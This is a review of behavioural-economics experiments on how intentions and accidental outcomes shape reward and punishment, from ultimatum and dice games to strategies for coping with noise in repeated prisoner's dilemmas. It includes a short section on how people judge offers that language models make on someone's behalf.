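| Gives 3 | +2.64 | −0.30 | +4 | 0 |
| Gives 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 | +9 | 0 |

For each extra point that the first player gave or refrained from taking, second players raised their response by about 1.2 points when a person chose the move and by about 0.3 points when it was set by dice. With dice, the median second player neither rewarded nor punished, whatever the roll. Using dice weakened punishment and reward by similar proportions, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that intent matters only when people retaliate.

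The harshest sanctions show the problem for inequity aversion most clearly. A first player who takes 6 points has 18 and leaves the second player with 6. The second player can then spend all 6 to reduce both players to zero. Each point spent narrows the gap by 2, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula anyone with an α above 1/2 would spend them all, whether a person or dice determined the move. At least a quarter of second players did this when a person had chosen to take the points, but when dice determined the move, no more than about a quarter imposed any sanction at all.

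Individual patterns changed too. When a person chose the first move, all second players departed from pure self-interest in response to at least one move, and 76% followed a recognisable pattern of rewarding gifts or punishing losses. When dice chose it, 39% followed such a pattern and 30% never rewarded or punished anything. The rest in each group responded unsystematically (for instance, by rewarding one gift and punishing a larger one). With a human partner, 21% rewarded without punishing and 15% punished without rewarding. Most reciprocity models give a person a single level of concern for both rewarding and punishing, so they don't predict either pattern.

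Falk and colleagues mention one way their method could exaggerate the effect. People may get angry at another person's unkind move even when they only imagine it, but at a bad roll of the dice only when they suffer it. Because second players answered before the roll, the experiment would have missed their anger at a bad roll.

### Experiments where intent made little difference

Several experiments on rewards found that it hardly mattered whether a person had chosen the kind act. Charness (2004) had either an employer or a random process set a worker's wage, and workers responded to generous wages in much the same way. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (1998) and Cox (2004) also reported little or no effect of intent on rewards. Together with Offerman's result for helpful moves, these findings are substantial evidence against a large role for intent in rewards.

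Falk and colleagues suggest several explanations. In most of these games, a kind response cost the responder less than it gave the partner, so people who wanted to increase the total payoff had a reason to be kind even if nobody had been kind to them. Falk and colleagues removed this motive by making rewards a transfer of points that left the total unchanged. In the studies by Charness, Bolton and colleagues, and Cox, first players could be more or less generous but could not hurt anyone, which may have made their intentions less noticeable. Charness's participants also met a new partner in each of ten rounds, and one round may have affected their decisions in the next.

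These explanations are plausible, but the dice experiment does not distinguish between them because it changed all of these features at once. Cox and Deck's trust game provides a little evidence. In that game, the second player divides $40 either way, so a wish to increase the total can't explain cooperation, and the first player cannot hurt the second. The source of the move still made a difference of about 30 points. This makes the wish to increase the total a better candidate than the lack of a harmful option, although the evidence is only one comparison, with 77 second players.

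A simpler possibility is that intent has a modest effect on rewards that small experiments sometimes miss. Finding no significant difference does not show that the difference is zero, particularly if many participants would have been generous anyway.

### Unequal outcomes that nobody chose

People still respond to some outcomes that their partner was not responsible for. The table compares responses to a deliberate move with responses to the same outcome when nobody chose it. For the two ultimatum experiments, the deliberate offer is the one made when the proposer could also have offered 5/5.

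| Experiment | Response | Partner chose | Nobody chose | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-game ultimatum | Rejected 8/2 | 44% | 18% | 41% |
| Twelve-game ultimatum (Hamburg) | Rejected 8/2 | 57% | 35% | 61% |
| Trust game | Cooperated | 64% | 34% | 54% |
| Dice game, 6 points taken | Average sanction | 8.09 | 1.43 | 18% |
| Dice game, 6 points given | Average reward | 6.55 | 1.39 | 21% |

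Nicklisch and Wolff take the 18% who rejected a forced 8/2 offer as a sign that dislike of inequality, as well as reciprocity, causes rejections. Having each person decide twice identifies such people more directly. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a guide for teachers, describes how to do this with a 16/4 split. A responder first decides what to do if the other player chooses this split over 10/10. In a separate game, the other player has no move, and the responder either accepts the 16/4 split or reduces both payoffs to zero. Someone who destroys the money in both games dislikes the inequality itself, while someone who does so only in the first is punishing the choice. The guide tells teachers to expect between 5% and 20% of responders to destroy the money when nobody chose the split.

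The share that remains varies widely across experiments, so the figures don't yield a single outcome weight for people in general. Differences in procedure could matter. In the dice game, each second player watched the roll, whereas a proposer with no alternative still formally makes an offer, and some responders may hold that offer against them. The responses also mean different things. Giving $15 to someone who had no say may be ordinary generosity rather than a response to anything, and such generosity presumably also accounts for some of the cooperation after deliberate trust.

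In the dice game, the evidence that second players still responded to the first move is uncertain. The slope of 0.3 was significant only at the 10% level. Falk and colleagues also found a highly significant rank correlation of 0.87 between the move set by the dice and the average response, but it uses only the 13 averages and ignores how much individuals differed. The 39% of second players who rewarded or punished in a recognisable pattern are better evidence that outcomes still mattered to some people.

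### What taking away choice leaves open

Someone who only copies their partner's last move would respond the same way whether an offer was decided by a coin flip, forced or made deliberately. Many people respond differently to these cases, so copying doesn't describe their behaviour well. This doesn't show that they would forgive a partner who harmed them by accident.

The coin and dice experiments also leave control as a rival explanation. Someone who punishes every harm that another person causes, including harm by accident, would go easy on dice too, since the partner did not cause anything. (The three-dice game of Cushman and colleagues separates control from intent.)

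Some of the ultimatum comparisons avoid this problem. Proposers choosing between 8/2 and 5/5 had full control of the offer, as did those choosing between 8/2 and 10/0. Responders rejected 8/2 about five times as often in the first case, and control can't explain the difference. Those games are open to the objection about reference points, which the coin and dice experiments largely answer by keeping the alternatives in view. No single comparison excludes both rival explanations, but each design addresses the objection to the other, and intent is the simplest explanation for both sets of results.

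None of these experiments tests cases where a partner intends one outcome but causes another. A person who halves their punishment when the partner had no choice might still retaliate in full after a well-meant move goes wrong. The drop in punishment between chosen and random moves is therefore a poor guide to how much weight a person gives to intentions.

### Offers from a language model

A machine's offer is harder to classify as intentional or unintentional than a roll of the dice. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly to low ultimatum offers from humans than from computers, and suggested that a computer's offer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. But in recent experiments with AI systems, responders demanded more when a language model made the offer (Dvorak et al., 2025) and were more likely to reject a low offer from an AI system than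 from a human (Borthakur et al., 2025).

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked whether the difference comes from people's norms. Participants rated how socially appropriate a decision was on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to values from −1 to 1. They earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one in their group, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would say. In every condition with a language model, a person had delegated the decision to the model.

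The first experiment, with 1,153 people in the UK, used a dictator game, in which one side divides £10 and the recipient has no say. Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both humans and language models, but they rated the model's decision lower for every gift from £0 to £7, by between 0.10 and 0.21. If they had done so because they saw the model's choices as greedy, they should not have rated its equal split lower, yet that rating was 0.20 lower, almost the largest difference. A dislike of delegating such a decision may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because the ratings of humans and models did not differ significantly for gifts of £8 or more.

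The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. Participants thought it just as acceptable for a language model to reject an offer on a person's behalf as for the person to do so. Overall, Niszczota and Antoniou found that participants considered it more appropriate to reject a language model's offer than a human's. The difference came entirely from generous offers (6 to 10 out of 10), for which participants rated rejection 0.12 to 0.17 higher when the offer came from a language model. For offers of 5 or less, the differences were below 0.09 in either direction and not statistically significant.

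Only the low offers bear on intent. If people thought a machine's low offer carried no ill will, they should have found rejecting it less appropriate than rejecting a person's, just as most people are more lenient when dice set the offer. They didn't, which fits with treating the machine's low offer much like a person's. But the participants were judging what others would consider appropriate, and people don't always act on such judgements. They also knew that a person had handed the decision to the model and would keep the rest of the money, so their answers may reflect intentions they attributed to that person rather than to the machine.

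Niszczota and Antoniou explain the result for generous offers in a similar way. A language model that gives away 8 of 10 points is being generous with somebody else's money, and participants may have thought this unfair to the person it represented. A human who makes the same offer has chosen to give up their own money. An experimenter could test whose intentions matter to people by keeping the model's offer the same and varying the user's instructions to it.

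## Accidental outcomes in one-shot games

When a partner means well but causes a bad result, many people punish the partner even if they know what the partner intended. The evidence comes mostly from two-player games played once, in which a player's choice and a die roll or coin flip together determine the result. Luck has a large effect in some of these games and a small one in others.

### The trembling-hand game

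In Cushman and colleagues' three-dice game, Player 1 chooses a die to divide $10 with Player 2. The dice have the following odds.

| Die | Selfish: Player 1 keeps $10 | Fair: $5 each | Generous: Player 2 gets $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish die | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Fair die | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| Generous die | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |

Player 2 can then add up to $9 to Player 1's earnings or subtract up to $9, at no cost. Three dice and three splits make nine combinations, and Player 2 wrote down a response to each before learning which die Player 1 had chosen or how it had landed. This gave the researchers responses even to rare events, such as a generous die landing on a selfish split. They applied Player 2's response in only one game in ten, and both players knew this. Player 1 could therefore usually be selfish without punishment, so Player 2 had little reason to see a fair choice as an attempt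 to earn a reward.

Thirty pairs played this game. Another 30 played a "no-control" version, in which Player 1 had to roll a single die that gave each split the same chance. In a "full-control" version, also with 30 pairs, Player 1 chose the split.

In the trembling-hand game, 11 of the 30 responders reacted only to the split, 14 reacted to both the split and the die, and none reacted to the die alone. The other five added $9 in every case.

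The researchers used a regression to estimate how each die and each split changed the average response. The table adds up these estimates for each combination of die and split and shows the difference, in dollars, from a fair die that landed on a fair split.

| | Selfish split | Fair split | Generous split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish die | −6.09 | −0.86 | +1.74 |
| Fair die | −3.82 | 0 | +2.60 |
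| Generous die | −3.47 | +0.35 | +2.77 |

Rolling a selfish split with the fair die lowered the response by $3.82, while choosing the selfish die but rolling a fair split lowered it by only $0.86. Choosing the generous die instead of the fair one had no significant effect. A selfish die and a selfish split together lowered the response by an estimated $6.09, but this figure is uncertain because it includes an extra $1.41 for the combination, which was also not significant. When the researchers kept only the significant effects, a selfish split lowered the response by $4.29 and a selfish die by $1.47.

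These figures understate the importance of intent, because less money depended on the choice of die than on the roll. The fair die gives Player 2 an average of $5, which is $2.50 more than the selfish die, while a fair split gives Player 2 $5 more than a selfish one. Responders therefore took away about 59 cents per dollar of expected loss from the choice of die, and about 86 cents per dollar of actual loss from the split. The effect of outcomes was still larger, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 3.

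### Why people punish bad luck

Cushman and colleagues explain the result with their "control" account, which holds that people are responsible for whatever they partly control. In their example, two brothers with poor aim each fire a shot. One intends to kill but misses, while the other intends only to frighten but kills someone. In Massachusetts, the first could expect five to ten years in prison and the second a life sentence.

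Inequality aversion is a simpler explanation, but it accounts for only part of the drop in responses after a selfish split, which leaves Player 1 $10 ahead whatever caused it. The no-control version measures this part, since Player 1 had no say in the result. Responders there gave $2.17 less after a selfish split than after a fair one. The drop was $2.12 larger in the trembling-hand game, and inequality aversion can't explain the difference because the splits were the same in both games. Generous splits raised the response by about $2.50 in both, so the control account seems to apply only to bad results.

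The estimated effects of intent ($1.47), inequality ($2.17) and control ($2.12) add up to $5.76 (the paper gives $5.83). In the full-control version, responders gave $5.77 less after a selfish split than after a fair one. With only 30 pairs, a 95% interval for the full-control figure runs from about $3.60 to $8, so the data are too imprecise to establish such a close match.

Responders seem to have understood the odds, so confusion probably doesn't explain why some ignored the choice of die. When the researchers asked them to guess which die Player 1 would choose, 22 said the selfish one and eight said the fair one, and 28 of the 30 explained their guess by the die's most likely result. The 14 who took the choice of die into account still lowered their response by $4.18 when a fair die landed badly.

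Responders could subtract at most $5 from a player who received $5, which limited how harshly they could punish a selfish choice that turned out fairly. This limit probably made little difference, because nobody subtracted the full $5 after a fair split.

The control account applies even if Player 1 was not careless. The fair and generous dice had the same 1/6 chance of a selfish split, so a player who chose the fair die could not have made that result less likely and had nothing to learn from being punished for it. Cushman and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from repeated dealings, where punishing an accident can teach a partner to avoid it and protects against partners who only pretend that a harm was accidental. The habit would be useful only when the partner has some influence over the result, which would explain why responders were more lenient in the no-control version.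 The experiment did not test this conjecture.

### When punishment costs money

Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for judging a decision by its result when the result gives no further information about the decision. Punishment was free in the trembling-hand game, so the bias there might have disappeared if people had needed to pay to punish.

In Brownback and Kuhn's (2019) experiment in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, one player (the principal) wins $6 if a six-sided die lands on a winning number. The principal starts with one winning number, and the other player (the agent) can buy up to four more for the principal at 50 cents each. After seeing how many numbers the agent bought and how the die landed, the principal can punish the agent by paying 25 cents for each dollar taken from the agent, up to $4.

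Each number the agent bought reduced the average punishment by 36 cents, while a winning roll reduced it by 67 cents, nearly twice as much. Inequality aversion cannot be the only cause of the punishment, because principals who won were at least as well off as the agent but still took an average of 40 cents.

The researchers also recruited people online who had no stake in the roll and were poorer than both players whatever the outcome. These outsiders could pay 10 cents for each dollar they took from the agent. A winning roll reduced their punishment by 28 cents and each purchased number reduced it by 20 cents, so winning had the same effect as 1.4 purchased numbers. Disappointment at losing can't explain this, since the outsiders lost nothing on a bad roll.

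Brownback and Kuhn suggest that luck affects what people believe about the agent's character. They showed another group of outsiders a single round and paid them for correctly guessing how many numbers the agent bought on average over the whole session. The guess rose by 0.46 for each number bought in that round and by 0.16 if the roll won, so lucky agents seemed slightly more generous than unlucky ones who had bought as many numbers. But a winning roll affected these guesses only about a third as much as an extra purchased number did, while it affected the outsiders' punishments as much as 1.4 extra numbers. Mistaken beliefs therefore probably explain only part of the bias.

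In another version, principals had to decide on a punishment before seeing the roll. Each purchased number then reduced punishment by 57 cents instead of 36, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Seeing the result may therefore weaken people's response to what the agent did. Yet when principals could choose for free whether to see the roll before deciding, nearly 90% looked.

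People even punish others for results that affect nobody. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) had an agent choose between a lottery and a sure payment on behalf of a principal. Everyone then watched the die roll that decided the lottery, including principals whose agent had chosen the sure payment. The principal could divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between that agent and another picked at random.

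When the agent chose the sure payment, the roll made no difference to anyone's earnings, but principals still gave the agent less if the lottery would have won. The difference was significant in six of the seven rounds with enough data to test it, and the bias persisted in further sessions where giving money cost the principal something.

Inequality aversion can't explain this result, because the principal received the same sure payment whatever the die showed. The control account doesn't easily explain it either, since the agent had no influence over the roll. But the agent did control the choice, and the roll made that choice look good or bad in hindsight. Gurdal and colleagues argue that principals were applying the rule of paying by results, which comes from situations where they can't see how much effort someone has made. There, the rule gives people a reason to try harder, even though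 it sometimes penalises bad luck.

### Good intentions in a wage experiment

*The Road to Hell* (Charness and Levine, 2004) found that luck mattered much less than intent in a different kind of game. A student playing a firm paid a student playing a worker either $4 or $8. A coin toss then raised or lowered the worker's pay by $2. After seeing the result, the worker could pay $1 to raise or lower the firm's earnings by $4, or do nothing. A worker could therefore end up with $6 through either a high wage and bad luck or a low wage and good luck.

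The experiment involved 244 students, who each took part in two rounds with different partners. The table combines the two versions of the game.

| Wage and luck | Worker's pay | Rewarded the firm | Punished the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wage, good luck | $10 | 59% | 3% |
| High wage, bad luck | $6 | 28% | 6% |
| Low wage, good luck | $6 | 6% | 31% |
| Low wage, bad luck | $2 | 5% | 35% |

Averaged over good and bad luck, a low wage raised the punishment rate by 29 percentage points compared with a high wage. Bad luck raised it by only about 3 points. Luck mattered more for rewards. Good luck raised the reward rate by 16 points, while a high wage raised it by 38. *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (Charness and Levine, 2007), the published version of the study, likewise describes the response to intentions as strong and the response to outcomes as more modest.

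Much of the effect of luck on rewards seems to come from concern about how the money was divided. In one version of the game, the coin toss changed only the worker's pay. Workers rewarded a high wage 60% of the time after good luck and 39% after bad luck, and the effect of luck on their responses was not significant. In the other version, any money the worker lost on the coin toss went to the firm, and the reward rate fell from 58% after good luck to 14% after bad luck. Workers may have felt that a firm that had gained $2 at their expense needed no further reward.

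The version where the coin moved money between the players is also the best test of intent. A high wage with bad luck and a low wage with good luck both left the firm with $8 and the worker with $6. Workers punished the firm in 2 of 22 cases after the high wage (9%) and in 16 of 40 cases after the low wage (40%). Workers who responded only to payoffs would have punished at the same rate in both.

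Luck mattered much less here than in the dice game, but the experiments differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. Punishment cost $1 here instead of being free, though Brownback and Kuhn found a large outcome bias even when punishment was costly. The stakes were also more balanced, since the wage and the coin toss each changed the worker's pay by $4. Finally, a high wage always cost the firm $4 more than a low one and never left the worker with less than $6, whereas a fair die could leave Player 2 with nothing.

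The way researchers collected responses may also matter. Workers responded to one actual result at a time, while Player 2 in the dice game filled in a worksheet covering all nine combinations. Charness and Levine worry that people who see many cases together may try to give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Evidence from written scenarios suggests that seeing the cases together didn't create the outcome bias in the dice game. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, the effect of outcomes on blame was half as large when people judged lucky and unlucky versions together as when they saw just one. The punishments they recommended depended on the outcome either way.

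### Punishing a partner or leaving one

The effect of an accident also depends on what people are asked to judge or decide. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, describes an experiment that used a story about a student welding with a partner. Versions of the story differed in whether the student wanted to burn her partner, whether she expected to, and whether she did. Whether the partner was burned had almost no effect on how wrong people thought the student's action was, but it did affect how much they blamed her.

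In Martin and Cushman's two-dice game, the outcome likewise mattered more for punishing than for leaving. Each die produced the split it favoured two-thirds of the time. Responders who could add or subtract up to $2 gave 61 cents more when the other player chose the fair die, and also 61 cents more when the split was fair. For responders who could stay or switch partners, the other player's choice of the selfish die multiplied the odds of leaving by about 32. A selfish split roughly doubled those odds, but this effect was not significant at the 5% level.

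Martin and Cushman also see punishing accidents as a teaching habit that doesn't work in this game. The decision to leave a partner depends instead on predicting how the partner will behave next, and an accident is poor evidence of that.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Twelve of the 31 responders who could punish or reward gave the same response in every case, usually adding the full $2, compared with three of the 31 who could stay or leave. Among the rest, 74% of those who could punish or reward responded to the outcome, compared with 29% of those who could stay or leave. This difference was significant, but it was not significant when all responders were included. It became significant with or without the uniform responders only after the researchers added hypothetical answers from the players who had rolled the dice.

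The two groups also had different incentives. Leaving always took effect and could change the responder's earnings in the next round, while punishment took effect only one time in twelve and could not change later earnings. When a pilot version combined punishment with a second round, responders hardly ever punished or rewarded, and they said this was because they were afraid of retaliation.

In a series of public goods experiments at Indiana University, groups of five players decided each round how many of their 10 points to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A computer changed each contribution by 2 to 4 points in either direction, and everyone saw both the intended and actual amounts. Participants could then fine another player, giving up a quarter of a point for each point removed, or exclude the player from later rounds without giving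 up any. Among 351 students, fines depended more on what a player had actually contributed, and exclusions more on what the player had intended to contribute.

The same students made both kinds of decision, so differences between groups can't explain this result. But the pattern appeared only after the opening round, in which intended and actual contributions had similar effects on both fines and exclusions. The other four players were computer programs, although participants knew only that they might be.

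A follow-up with 258 students tested whether participants fined others for failing to contribute more to allow for errors. For some participants, the computer carried out half of all contributions as intended and replaced the other half with random numbers. Players could not prevent a low random number, but fines depended on the actual contribution as much as before. This is evidence against carelessness as the explanation, though it leaves open the broader idea that people are held responsible for results they partly control.

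The difference between punishing and leaving may also help explain why Rand and colleagues found that most people responded only to intentions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with visible errors. Martin and Cushman suggest that players in that game use defection to withdraw from a partner rather than to punish.

### Outcome effects and last-move copiers

Many people who understand what their partner intended still respond to accidents, so an experimenter can't identify a last-move copier just by showing that accidents affect its behaviour. But a player that consistently responds differently to cases with the same outcome, such as Charness and Levine's two ways of ending up with $6, isn't a pure copier, even if luck affects its behaviour more than intent does.

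Responses that don't differ with intent are harder to interpret. In the trembling-hand game, 11 of the 30 responders ignored the choice of die when setting their responses. All but two of the 30 explained their guess about Player 1 by the most likely roll, so at least nine of the 11 seem to have understood what the choice of die showed about intent, though their responses alone would have suggested that they didn't.

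Asking an agent what its partner intended can show whether it misunderstood the intent or understood it but gave it no weight. Letting the agent choose whether to stay with the partner, as well as whether to punish them, can then show whether it uses that understanding elsewhere. Someone who fines a partner for an accident but chooses to keep playing with them is not simply copying the partner's last move, although the fines alone might suggest that.

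## Inferring intent from noisy moves in repeated games

In the one-shot games with dice and coin tosses, players usually knew what their partner had chosen. In a repeated game with execution noise, they often see only the realised move and have to judge from earlier rounds whether a defection was deliberate. Several well-known strategies limit the damage from errors without inferring intent.

### One accident between two copiers

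Suppose players A and B both use tit-for-tat, and in round 3 the computer changes B's intended cooperation (C) to a defection (D).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's realised move | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| B's intended move | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| B's realised move | C | C | **D** | C | D | C |

In round 4, A copies B's defection from round 3, while B copies A's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting. The defection in round 3 was an accident, but the players intend all the later ones. With the payoffs of Rand and colleagues, each player alternates between getting 3 points for defecting alone and −2 for cooperating alone, which averages 0.5 points a round instead of the 1 point from mutual cooperation.

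The alternation lasts until the next error. If that error turns an intended defection into cooperation, both players go back to cooperating. If it turns intended cooperation into defection, both players defect until another error occurs.

The long-run cooperation rate follows from one equation. Let c be the chance that a player's realised move in some round is cooperation. The partner copies that move, so the partner intends to cooperate in the next round with the same chance, and the computer then flips the intended move with probability ε:

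next c = (1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c) = ε + (1 − 2ε)c

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

next c − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(c − ½)

The distance between the cooperation rate and one half therefore shrinks by the same factor every round, so cooperation approaches one half for any ε between 0 and 1. A lower ε only slows the decline. At ε = 1/8, cooperation falls from 88% in round 1 to 55% in round 8. At ε = 0.01, it takes about 34 rounds to fall to 75%. Molander (1985) likewise found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

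*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) points out that when two tit-for-tat players face noise, the four combinations of moves are equally common in the long run, so each player earns the average of the four payoffs. Here that average is (1 − 2 + 3 + 0)/4 = 0.5 points a round. Two players who respond only to intended moves always intend to cooperate. At ε = 1/8 the computer carries out 7/8 of their moves correctly, so each earns 0.875 points a round. The difference is smaller in short matches. If matches continue with probability 7/8, as in the experiment by Rand and colleagues, two tit-for-tat players would average about 0.64 points a round.

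### Forgiving at random

Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation but sometimes also cooperates after a defection. If it forgives a share g of defections, the long-run cooperation rate between two generous players solves

c = ε + (1 − 2ε)[c + g(1 − c)]

Boerlijst and colleagues describe a version that forgives one defection in three. At ε = 1/8, this gives c = 0.75, and each player earns 0.75 points per round.

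This generosity can be exploited, because the player forgives deliberate defections as often as accidental ones. A partner who always intends to defect would earn about 1.06 points a round from a player who forgives one defection in three, compared with 0.75 from generous play. Molander found that players can be somewhat generous without risking exploitation. Here, a partner who intends to cooperate instead of defect raises the chance of realised cooperation by 3/4 and gives up 1.5 points on average. This also makes the generous player more likely to cooperate in the next round, which earns the partner 3 × 3/4 × 3/4 × (1 − g), or about 1.69(1 − g) points, where g is the chance of forgiving a defection. The gain exceeds the loss only if g is below 1/9, and at that limit two generous players earn 0.625 points a round.

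That calculation assumes the game is unlikely to end. With a 7/8 chance of another round, the gain is at most 1.48 points even if the partner never forgives, so a selfish player facing tit-for-tat would do slightly better by defecting. More generally, Rand and colleagues report that with these payoffs, the only equilibrium is for both players always to defect if they can't see intended moves, but a cooperative equilibrium is possible if they can.

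A forgiving strategy can be deterministic. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game in which players take turns, and cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 3. Their Forgiver strategy defects once after the partner defects, then cooperates again even if the partner has defected a second time. Over 100 rounds with 5% noise, two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each and two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5 each, compared with 200 for uninterrupted cooperation. An unconditional defector earned 148.4 points against Forgiver but only 24.8 against tit-for-tat. A population of Forgivers could still resist unconditional defectors, because a Forgiver earned more against another Forgiver than a defector did. In very long games at this noise level, this resistance requires the benefit of cooperation to be at least about 2.3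 times its cost.

### Keeping track of who was at fault

In contrite tit-for-tat, the player who made an error repairs it. Each player has a *standing*, either good or bad. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts a player in bad standing unless the defection is justified, meaning that the player was in good standing and the partner was not. A contrite player cooperates unless defecting would be justified. The table shows the accident from round 3 replayed between two contrite players.

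| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's realised move | C | D | C |
| B's realised move | **D** (accident) | C | C |
| A's standing afterwards | good | good | good |
| B's standing afterwards | bad | good | good |

A retaliates once, B accepts the punishment without retaliating, and both cooperate from round 5. At ε = 1/8, a fifth of rounds have exactly one player in bad standing. Half of the realised moves in those rounds are cooperative, compared with 7/8 in the others, so the overall cooperation rate is 80%.

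"Fault" here, like standing, depends on realised moves rather than intent, so B would have lost standing in the same way by defecting on purpose. A last-move copier would also have retaliated in round 4, as A did. The two strategies differ in round 5, when a copier in B's position would defect in response to A's defection, while a contrite player cooperates.

Contrition works only if both players agree on what happened. Boerlijst and colleagues show that if one contrite player mistakes the other's cooperation for defection, the two fall into the same alternating retaliation as players who copy each other's last move. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) leaves contrition out of its main analysis because the strategy needs public information about each player's standing. Players must also be able to see their own errors, as they could in the experiment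 by Rand and colleagues.

Another simple remedy is win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After a single accidental defection, both players defect once and then cooperate again. The table compares how each strategy does against itself in very long games with ε = 1/8.

| Strategy | Reply to a partner's defection | Points a round |
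|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defects | 0.50 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/9 | Cooperates one time in nine | 0.63 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Defects after cooperating, cooperates after defecting | 0.71 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | Cooperates one time in three | 0.75 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Defects if only the partner was at fault | 0.80 |
| Responding to intended moves only | Cooperates if the defection was an accident | 0.88 |

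The best remedy also depends on the partner. In tournaments and simulations, *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that the generous version was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, while the contrite version was more effective against those who had.

### Spotting accidents by their pattern

Unlike these remedies, the program that Au and Nau (2006) built in *Accident or Intention* is designed to detect whether a particular defection was an accident. It keeps a set of rules, initially those of tit-for-tat, for how the partner responds to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. If the partner responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, the program treats that response as a fixed rule.

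When a move breaks a fixed rule, the program provisionally treats it as an error and keeps playing as if the rule held. A later move that fits the rule resets the count of violations. If the violations continue, the program treats the partner's behaviour as changed and starts to learn new rules. Au and Nau's best version waited for more than four violations. Waiting is useful because errors can cluster. With 10% noise, there is an 84% chance that the computer flips a player's move in two consecutive rounds at some point in a 200-round game.

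Au and Nau entered the program in a 2005 tournament with 10% noise and 165 entries. The best version came third, behind two programs that had teams of other entries feeding them points. Tit-for-tat came 33rd, and tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came 30th. The percentages below come from games against the 105 programs outside such teams.

| Program | Both cooperated | Cooperated while the partner defected | Average score, all games |
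|---|---|---|---|
| Au and Nau's best version | 54% | 15% | 408.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 388.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 388.2 |

Tit-for-two-tats achieved as much mutual cooperation as Au and Nau's program, but its partners took advantage of it more often because it forgives all of them equally, while the program judges each partner by its record.

Au and Nau acknowledge a weakness in the method. A "hypocrite" could play tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defect on purpose, and the program can't distinguish those defections from noise.

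### The chance that a defection was an accident

Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much a defection reveals about intent. Let p be the chance, judged before seeing the move, that the partner means to cooperate. There are two ways to observe a defection:

- The partner meant to cooperate and the computer flipped the move, with probability pε.
- The partner meant to defect and the computer carried it out, with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε).

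By Bayes' rule, the chance that an observed defection was an accident is the probability of the accidental route divided by the total:

P(accident) = pε / [pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)]

This is above one half when pε > (1 − p)(1 − ε), which simplifies to p > 1 − ε. A defection is therefore more likely to be accidental than deliberate only if partners like this one choose to defect less often than the computer makes errors.

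When ε = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the chance of an accident is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68. With the same ε, the chance falls to 0.5 at p = 0.9 and 0.1 at p = 0.5. The table also covers a lower and a higher noise level.

| Prior p that the partner means to cooperate | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

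A defection is less likely to be an accident when errors are rare. If the computer errs only once in a hundred moves, even a partner who means to cooperate 95% of the time probably defected on purpose. Repeated defections are also less likely to be accidental. If the partner has a single fixed intention, which is to cooperate with probability p = 0.95, and the error rate is ε = 0.1, the chance that the defections were accidental falls from 0.68 after one to 0.19 after two in a row.

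The same calculation applies to unexpected cooperation. A cooperative move is more likely to be accidental than deliberate only if p is below ε, so a player should discount cooperation only from a partner who almost always intends to defect.

A player can estimate p from earlier rounds, and the estimate should depend on the previous round in particular. If A's move came out as a defection in that round, a tit-for-tat partner will intend to defect in this one, and A has little reason to suspect an error. If both players cooperated, a defection by this partner is almost certainly an accident.

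The rule also determines how often Au and Nau's hypocrite could deliberately defect and be forgiven. A player who forgives whenever an accident is the more likely explanation, and who doesn't look for other clues, will excuse every defection by a partner who deliberately defects at just under the noise rate. At ε = 0.1, the partner can deliberately defect in nearly one round in ten.

### When both players infer intent

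Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that uses this kind of inference in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent treats the players' intended moves as hidden and the realised moves as noisy evidence of them. It is given ε but has to learn how the partner's next intention depends on the previous round. It chooses moves both to earn points and to learn about the partner. A comparison agent learns and plans in the same way but does not represent intended moves. Mahadew and Shock ran each pairing 30 times, with 5,000 rounds per run, at noise levels from 0 to 0.25.

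Mahadew and Shock report that the agent with hidden intentions outperformed the comparison agent against tit-for-tat at every noise level except the highest, where the two performed similarly. But the advantage may be small. In the shorter runs used to choose settings, both agents averaged 2.57 points a round at ε = 0.1, though the intention model had more mutual cooperation (63% of rounds versus 57%). The comparison agent also had no information about ε. They say that giving it starting beliefs that reflect the noise recovers much of the advantage, so not all of the benefit comes from representing intentions.

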